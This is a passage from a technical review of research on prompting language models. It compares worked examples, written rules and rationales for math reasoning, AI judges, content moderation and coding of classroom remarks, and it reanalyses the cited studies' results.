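In *From Harm to Help*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) tested Qwen3 models and distilled versions of R1, which are smaller models trained on R1's output. For each question, they retrieved similar solved problems with long rationales written by R1 to use as examples. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition with 30 questions, one example lowered accuracy by about 6 to 16 points, and three lowered it by up to 35. On GPQA's hard science questions, three examples lowered accuracy by 4 to 8 points.

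The researchers attribute the distilled models' losses to treating a new problem as if it were the same as a similar worked example, and to failing to carry over the useful part of the example's method. In one case, the example's solution listed all the neighboring pairs that a seating rule prohibited. The new question prohibited three people in a row, but the model applied the ban on pairs. An unfamiliar style cannot explain the losses, since these models learned R1's style.

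Their other illustration is less convincing. The new problem asks for numbers divisible by 22 that use each digit from 1 to 8 once. The model copied a step from the example and concluded that the digits in odd positions and those in even positions both sum to 18. Copying the step did no harm because this conclusion is true, although the researchers treat it as a mistake. The digits total 36, and divisibility by 11 requires the two sums to differ by a multiple of 11, which is possible here only if they are equal.

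### Turning the example into advice

Wang and colleagues then had the model compare the solved example with the new problem and write down which parts of the method should carry over. Finally, the model solved the new problem with only this advice in the prompt, so it could no longer copy the example's solution.

This turned the losses into gains, but it also uses the model three times per question. The fairest comparison is therefore with a majority vote over three ordinary attempts:

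| Model and test | No example | Vote over three | Advice from an example |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, AIME | 42.0 | 46.7 | 48.0 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, AIME | 50.0 | 51.3 | 54.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, AIME | 36.0 | 39.3 | 41.3 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GPQA | 51.3 | 53.1 | 53.3 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, GPQA | 59.5 | 59.5 | 59.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, GPQA | 39.0 | 40.1 | 40.3 |

On AIME, the advice raised scores by 5.1 points on average and the vote raised them by 3.1, so most of the gain could come from the extra computation. The remaining 2 points equal about three answers out of 150 over five runs. On GPQA, the advice beat the vote by less than 0.2 points. The method clearly prevents the harm that the raw example does, but these results are weak evidence that the example adds anything.

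Larger models gained too. GPT-4.1, which was not trained to reason, rose from 34% to 48% on AIME, while the reasoning model o1-mini gained 2.7 points. *FLEx* also got better results from a general summary than from a list of explanations, so both experiments favor turning rationales into rules.

### Results in favor of examples

Ge, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Innate Reasoning is Not Enough*, reached the opposite conclusion about distilled R1 models. Five worked examples raised the 32-billion-parameter version from 10.0% to 43.3% on AIME 2024, and a single example raised it to 56.7%. The examples also cut its use of reconsidering phrases, such as "Wait", from 414 per question to fewer than 3.

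These gains probably come from repairing a poor setup. The 7-billion-parameter version scored 6.7% without examples, but in Wang and colleagues' tests the same model scored 42% on the following year's AIME. The prompt contained only the word "Question", the problem and the word "Answer". The model also always chose the most probable next word, which can trap it in a loop. Hundreds of reconsiderations per question look like such loops.

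One distilled model, built on Llama, had a more conversational prompt and a much better starting score on AIME, 36.7%. Five examples lowered that score to 23.3% and also lowered the model's scores on three of the other five tests. Ge and colleagues' results therefore suggest that examples help a reasoning-trained model when something else has gone wrong.

Large numbers of examples may affect these models differently than small numbers do. In *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* (Chung, Liu and colleagues, 2026), going from 16 to 128 worked examples raised Qwen3-14B's geometry score from 66.2% to 73.1%, and R1 and QwQ-32B also improved on mathematics. Models without reasoning training were unstable or got worse. But the tests started at 16 examples, so some of the improvement may only recover what the models had lost from the first 16.

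The content of the rationales explains only part of this gain. Chung and colleagues repeated the geometry test with the first example's rationale pasted into all the others. Qwen3-14B gained 3.6 points instead of 6.9, and Qwen3-8B gained 8.1 instead of 9.4. They conclude that the models learn procedures from the examples, but at least half of each model's gain remained when the rationales didn't match their problems. Even with 128 rationales, turning off thinking mode lowered Qwen3-14B's geometry score by 7 points, so the rationales did not replace the model's own reasoning.

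Examples can help more when the model doesn't know what to look for. *Rethinking Synthetic Rationale Supervision for Disease Prediction* (2026) tested whether models could predict disease, including dementia, from a patient's history. Five examples with reasoning by GPT-5.4 raised the average score from 0.563 to 0.648, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking of patients by risk. With the examples, Qwen3-8B mentioned neurological signs or delirium in 80% of cases, up from 13%. This is a gain outside mathematics, but the comparison was with no examples, so both the outcomes and the reasoning in the examples may have contributed.

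Examples can help R1 classify text. In *Explainable Sentiment Analysis with DeepSeek-R1* (2025), 30 examples raised its accuracy on five-level review ratings from 76.8% to 91.3%, so it is too strong to say that prompting with examples "consistently degrades" its performance. Examples can show where one rating ends and the next begins, which a model cannot work out by reasoning for longer.

### Tests on frontier models

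Most of this evidence comes from mathematics and from models with at most 32 billion parameters. The few tests on stronger models show smaller effects. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026), GPT-5 predicted which of two research ideas would succeed. Three examples barely changed its accuracy: +0.2 points at low reasoning effort, −0.6 at medium and −0.7 at high.

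When Chung and colleagues increased GPT-5.2's worked examples from 16 to 128, its geometry score stayed at 76%, but its score on questions about detective novels rose from 80.5% to 85.7%, about eight more correct answers. The order of the examples had a larger effect. With the same 16 geometry examples, GPT-5.2 scored 80.4% when the topics changed gradually and 72.7% when they changed abruptly. A frontier model can therefore be sensitive to worked examples even when adding more makes no difference.

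GPT-6.1 Terra, the newest model in these tests, did better on the hidden-grid task when it was shown solved puzzles. This result shows that examples still help on an unusual task, but Matsutani and colleagues ran the test with reasoning off or at a low setting, so we don't know whether examples would help a model that reasons at length. None of these frontier tests kept reasoning on while comparing prompts with no examples, examples with answers only, and the same examples with rationales, which is the comparison needed to find out whether rationales help such a model.

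## Evidence from AI labellers, AI judges and production prompts

Language models now do many routine classification jobs, such as picking the better of two chatbot replies, grading answers, and flagging posts that break a website's rules. Developers steer this work with rules, examples and rationales, and can check the results against human decisions. These jobs often have no single right answer that a model could reach by reasoning for longer, so the model's output depends heavily on how well the prompt conveys what its author wants.

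### Choosing the better reply

Developers often train chatbots on comparisons in which a person picked the better of two replies. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) had Google's PaLM 2 choose instead. Human raters liked summaries from a model trained on PaLM 2's choices as much as those from a model trained on people's choices.

To find the best prompt for this job, the researchers varied three things. The short rule did little more than ask which reply was better, while the detailed rule resembled the instructions that human raters usually get. The prompt contained up to two examples, or eight in one test. In some prompts the model also wrote a rationale before choosing, and any examples then contained rationales too. PaLM 2 saw each pair in both orders, to cancel out any preference for the first or second position. The table shows how often it agreed with the human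 choice, on 3,000 to 4,000 pairs per task:

| Rule | Rationales | Examples | Better summary | More helpful reply | Less harmful reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | No | 0 | 76.1% | 67.8% | 69.4% |
| Short | No | 1 | 76.0% | 67.1% | 71.7% |
| Short | No | 2 | 75.7% | 66.8% | 72.1% |
| Short | Yes | 0 | 77.5% | 69.1% | 70.6% |
| Detailed | No | 0 | 77.4% | 67.6% | 70.1% |
| Detailed | No | 1 | 76.2% | 67.6% | 71.5% |
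| Detailed | No | 2 | 76.3% | 67.3% | 71.6% |
| Detailed | No | 8 | 69.8% | – | – |
| Detailed | Yes | 0 | 78.0% | 67.8% | 70.1% |
| Detailed | Yes | 1 | 77.4% | 67.4% | 69.9% |
| Detailed | Yes | 2 | 76.8% | 67.4% | 69.2% |

These scores give the following interactions, in percentage points:

| Combination | Summary | Helpful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed rule and one example | −1.1 | +0.7 | −0.9 |
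| Detailed rule and two examples | −0.7 | +0.7 | −1.2 |
| Detailed rule and reasoning, no examples | −0.8 | −1.1 | −1.2 |
| Two examples and reasoning, under the detailed rule | −0.1 | −0.1 | −2.4 |

Ten of the 12 values are negative, but each would have a standard error of about 1.5 points if its four scores were independent. The actual standard error is probably smaller, because every prompt covered the same pairs. The 12 values also share many of the same scores, so they are not 12 independent pieces of evidence.

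Harmlessness was the only task on which the detailed rule and the examples both helped. The rule alone added 0.7 points and two examples alone added 2.7, but together they added 2.2, so the examples did slightly better without the rule. On helpfulness, each slightly lowered the score, and the interaction is positive only because the combined loss was smaller than the sum of the separate losses.

Lee and colleagues report that reasoning consistently improves agreement. Under the short rule it did, adding 1.2 to 1.4 points on every task. Under the detailed rule it added 0.6 points on summaries, 0.2 on helpfulness and nothing on harmlessness. With two examples added to the detailed rule, reasoning lowered agreement on harmlessness by 2.4 points. Those examples also included rationales, so the drop could come from them or from the model's own rationales.

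Examples never helped on summaries, and eight of them lowered agreement by 7.6 points. Lee and colleagues tried ten different single examples with the short rule, and the best only equaled the score without examples, so a bad choice of example doesn't explain the result, at least for single examples. They suggest that the model already understood the task well enough for examples to be a distraction. There may also have been little room to improve, since people agree with one another on only 73 to 77% of such comparisons. Agreement is probably higher on the pairs in this test, though, because it kept only those on which the human rater was confident.

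### When the criteria are already clear

A later experiment on grading found the same overlap between rules and reasoning, with larger effects. Yamauchi, Yano and Oyamada (2025), in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge*, had GPT-4o score replies from 1 to 5. The full prompt contained criteria, which described what each score meant, and a reference answer that deserved a 5. The researchers removed one or both, and compared scoring directly with writing feedback first. The table shows the correlation with human scores, using the average of five sampled scores per reply:

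| In the prompt | Direct | Reasoning first | Added by reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria and reference answer | 0.664 | 0.666 | +0.002 |
| Criteria | 0.641 | 0.638 | −0.003 |
| Reference answer | 0.570 | 0.591 | +0.021 |
| Neither | 0.422 | 0.487 | +0.065 |

Reasoning helped only when the criteria were missing, and it helped most when the reference answer was missing too. This may be because the model used its feedback to work out its own criteria, which it didn't need to do when the prompt supplied them.

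The same table crosses scoring criteria, which are a rule, with a reference answer, which is close to an example. Like an example, a reference answer shows what a good reply looks like instead of describing it, but it answers the very question that the judge is grading. For direct scoring, the interaction between criteria and reference answer is 0.664 − 0.641 − 0.570 + 0.422 = −0.125, and with reasoning it is −0.076. The two are therefore substitutes, but less so when the model reasons, since reasoning has already made up for part of what the bare prompt lacks. Disagreement among the human raters limits how high any correlation can go, which may account for some of the negative interaction.

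The criteria didn't have to be long. Describing only the lowest and highest scores worked at least as well as describing all five.

Newer judges also seem to need little reasoning when the prompt gives them the correct answer. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, had ten reasoning models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, decide whether 600 answers to very hard exam questions were correct, with the verified answer included in every prompt. Lowering the reasoning effort from medium to low changed accuracy by 0.1 points on average. The judges only had to compare two answers, so the result doesn't show that they could do without reasoning if they had to solve the questions themselves.

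### Reasoning that makes scores less informative

Writing a rationale before scoring can also obscure a judge model's uncertainty. Before a model writes a score, it assigns a probability to each possible score. Suppose it gives reply A a 60% chance of a 7 and a 40% chance of an 8, and reply B a 60% chance of a 7 and a 40% chance of a 6. The average is 7.4 for A and 6.6 for B, so the model favours A, even though the most probable score for both is 7. If the model first writes a rationale that concludes "good but not outstanding" for each reply, it may then give both a 7 with near certainty, leaving almost no difference between the averages.

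*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) measured how reasoning affects the spread of an AI judge's scores. It tested GPT-4o and three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on pairs of replies for which people had already chosen a winner. Reasoning always narrowed the spread. When GPT-4o scored replies one at a time on a scale from 0 to 1, the standard deviation of the scores on one benchmark was 0.039 with reasoning and 0.103 without.

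Judges that used average scores did better without reasoning in 30 of 40 comparisons. On that benchmark, removing the reasoning raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 72.7% to 79.3% with average scores, but only from 69.6% to 72.2% with the most probable score. The effect on GPT-4o, a stronger judge, was about a point. Its accuracy rose from 87.4% to 88.0% with average scores and fell from 85.1% to 84.0% with the most probable score.

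Small models still needed reasoning when they had to pick the better of two replies instead of scoring each. Without reasoning, the accuracy of Prometheus-2-7B, a model built for judging, fell from 75.4% to 33.4% on one benchmark. Guessing would give 50%, so the model was systematically picking the wrong reply, which looks more like a problem with the answer format than a lack of reasoning.

Lee and colleagues found that sampling several rationales and averaging the results lowered PaLM 2's agreement with people, even though averaging should restore some of the lost spread.

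### Judges that read someone else's reasoning

A rationale can also reach a judge as part of the answer it is grading. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) compares judges that saw only an answer with judges that also saw the chain of thought behind it:

| Judge | Passed, answer only | Passed, with reasoning | Right verdicts, answer only | Right verdicts, with reasoning |
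|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 63.8% | 93.6% | 54.6% | 41.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | 69.4% | 94.2% | 56.2% | 40.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 90.2% | 93.4% | 42.6% | 41.4% |

The published error rates imply that only about 36% of these answers were correct, so all three judges passed far too many even without the reasoning. The reasoning made the two smaller judges pass nearly every answer. The largest judge's pass rate barely changed, but only because it was already passing nine answers in ten.

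This harm differs in kind from those in the earlier experiments. The rationale in the prompt argues for one particular verdict, and it neither belongs to an example nor comes from the judge. A chain of thought can be persuasive even when it leads to a wrong answer.

### Strictness without accuracy

A longer prompt can change which mistakes a judge makes while barely affecting how many. Vaugrante and Hagendorff compared prompts at three levels of detail. The shortest gave a minimal instruction, the next added fuller instructions and four examples, and the longest added classification principles, a step-by-step reasoning procedure, and more examples. Accuracy averaged 96.5% and hardly depended on the prompt, but the share of errors in which the judge accepted a wrong answer fell from 81.3% with the shortest prompt to 52.4% with the longest.

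This shift is small in absolute terms. An accuracy of 96.5% leaves about 21 errors in 600 verdicts, so the average judge went from wrongly accepting about 17 answers to about 11, and wrongly rejected about six more than before. Much of the answer key also came from the judges' own verdicts. The researchers took the majority verdict as correct whenever at least 90% of the 60 combinations of model, prompt and reasoning effort agreed, so an error that nearly all the judges shared would count as a right answer.

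Whether a judge wrongly accepts or wrongly rejects answers can still matter more than how many errors it makes. If a developer uses a judge to filter training data, wrongly accepted answers stay in the data, which is worse than losing some good ones. Vaugrante and Hagendorff recommend minimal prompts and cheaper models because neither reduced accuracy much, but that advice is sensible only if it doesn't matter which kind of error the judge makes.

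The researchers also had the models rate sentences from 1 to 7 for sentiment and toxicity. More detailed prompts made no difference on sentiment. On toxicity, agreement with people rose from 0.910 to 0.941 (1 is perfect), and much of the gain came from prompts that used a scale from −3 to 3. On that scale models overrated toxicity, probably because zero suggests "neutral" rather than "moderately toxic". The longer prompts explained what each number meant, so detail helped where the short prompt was unclear, as the evidence theory predicts. But the rules and examples increased together from one prompt to the next, so the experiment cannot separate their effects.

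### Written policies and past decisions

Content moderation lets researchers compare rules and examples more directly, because a platform has both a written policy and a record of past decisions. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, tested both on 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky, which the researchers had labeled themselves. One prompt contained the full policy of about 3,000 words, and another contained ten past decisions for each type of violation and ten safe posts.

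The table covers 1,000 random posts. Precision is the share of flagged posts that really broke the rules, recall is the share of rule-breaking posts that the model flagged, and F1 combines the two:

| Model | Policy: precision | Policy: recall | Policy: F1 | Examples: precision | Examples: recall | Examples: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.59 |
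| Gemma 4 | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.52 | 0.31 | 0.92 | 0.47 |
| GPT-5.6 | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.27 | 0.88 | 0.42 |

The policy and the examples had about the same F1. But only 2.7% of the random posts broke the rules, so every recall figure depends on about 27 posts. Results were similar on 1,000 posts that resembled moderated ones, about 35% of which broke the rules. There, examples raised F1 by 0.01 for Gemini and Gemma and lowered it by 0.03 for GPT-5.6.

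Although F1 scores were similar, Gemma and GPT-5.6 caught more violations with examples and also flagged more harmless posts. This may be because, with nine types of violation, about 90 of the 100 examples were violations, which suggests a far higher rate than the real one. Many of the examples may also have been mislabelled by the researchers' standard, since they judged about a sixth of a sample of Bluesky's moderated posts to be safe.

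Typical cases of each violation worked best as examples. The past violations most similar to the new post worked much worse, because the models flagged too many posts, often as "rude". In *FLEx*, a similar solved question had helped, but here nearly all the similar cases were labelled as violations, so even a harmless post appeared among violations that looked like it.

Majumdar and colleagues also split the policy into short label definitions, the principles behind the rules, and detailed rules with exceptions. The detailed rules improved every model, while the principles helped mainly the Qwen models. So giving the reasons for a rule helped less than stating the rule more exactly.

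Using examples instead of the policy made Gemma about 6.5 times slower and roughly tripled the cost of using Gemini and GPT-5.6, because many of the examples contained images.

For small models on text alone, even a very short rule can beat examples. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Open-Domain Safety Policy Construction*, tested five kinds of harmful content, such as harassment. They compared a one-sentence definition, six randomly chosen examples, and longer rules that another model had drafted from web searches. These are the average F1 scores:

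| In the prompt | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| One-sentence definition | 0.752 | 0.810 |
| Six examples | 0.707 | 0.741 |
| Longer rules | 0.792 | 0.831 |

The examples hurt performance if they were added to the definition, but if they replaced it, they were only less effective than the definition. Either way, three safe and three unsafe posts cannot show much of the boundary of a broad category like harassment.

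A second test shows when a written rule is hard to replace. Wu and colleagues had GPT-4o apply an advertising company's policy with one section removed or rewritten. F1 for the section on misleading financial claims was 0.50 without the section, 0.55 with a one-sentence definition, 0.60 with the rules drafted from the web and 0.83 with the company's own text. For exploitative images, the drafted rules scored 0.91 and the company's text 0.92. The financial section depends on the company's own wording and disclaimers, which were not available from the model or the web. Past decisions might have conveyed some of them, but Wu and colleagues did not test this.

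Neither moderation study reports a prompt that combines the full policy with examples, so it is unknown whether their combined effect is larger or smaller than the sum of their separate effects. This matters in practice because *Policy-as-Prompt* (2025) presents that combination as an enhanced version of a policy-only prompt.

### Coding what teachers say

Vanacore and Kizilcec (2025), in *How well do Large Language Models Recognize Instructional Moves?*, came closer to combining the two. They had six models classify teachers' remarks in mathematics lessons, using categories such as "restating" and "pressing for reasoning". Their prompts contained definitions of the categories, one or three examples per category without the definitions, or the definitions with every example in the human coders' manual (3 to 13 per category). The table shows kappa, which measures agreement with expert coders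 beyond what chance would produce:

| Model | Definitions | One example each | Three examples each | Definitions and all examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.38 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5 | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| o3 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.45 |

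For every model, one example per category did at least as well as a definition. This suggests that a single example can replace a definition here, though the category names alone may convey a lot. A prompt with only the names would have tested this. Without one, the interaction between definitions and examples again can't be calculated.

Adding all the examples to the definitions raised kappa by 0.06 to 0.19 for the Claude and Gemini models and by 0.02 for GPT-5, but lowered it by 0.01 for o3. Vanacore and Kizilcec conclude that the two OpenAI models respond little to prompting. For GPT-5, this is true of kappa but not of F1, which rose from 0.53 to 0.59, close to Gemini 3 Pro's rise from 0.51 to 0.59. The two measures can diverge if examples help a model identify rare categories but also lead it to apply them to ordinary remarks. Reasoning training doesn't explain the difference between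 the companies' models, because both Gemini models reason too.

Even the best result was far from expert level. The human coders had agreed with one another at a kappa above 0.90, and nearly half of the moves Claude 4.5 Opus identified were wrong. The models did worst on categories that depend on a teacher's purpose, such as keeping the whole class together.

### Prompts found in code

Programmers' prompts rely heavily on rules. In *Prompts in the Wild*, Basmov, Goldberg and Tsarfaty (2026) collected about 57,600 different prompts from public GitHub code and used a language model to label their parts. The average prompt contained 6.85 separate instructions or pieces of information, of which 2.28 were constraints, such as a required format or something to avoid. About 27% of the prompts had no constraints, nearly 14% had five or more, and one had 155. About 31% included at least one instruction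 about what not to do.

Examples were much rarer. Demonstrations of the output format made up 3.3% of the uses of prompting techniques that the researchers counted, while assigning the model a role ("You are a search assistant") made up more than 45%. Examples also fell outside the ten most common kinds of prompt content, the tenth of which made up 2.9% of all pieces of content. Prompts averaged 6.85 pieces each, so there were fewer than 0.2 passages of examples per prompt, and at most about a fifth of the prompts contained one. The same limit applies to instructions about how to reason.

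The true share of examples could be higher. Programs often insert text into a prompt while running, and the researchers could recover only text they could trace in the code, so they would miss examples that a program looks up for each new question. The collection covers only public Python code that uses one of two common tools and excludes company software.

DeepSeek's advice to give R1 rules and no examples is close to what most of these programmers already do, but that doesn't show that they tested the alternatives. Basmov and colleagues note that assigning a role remains the most popular technique, although other researchers have found it does little for recent models. Convenience could explain the preference for rules just as well as better results could, because a rule takes a minute to write, while good examples require labeled cases.
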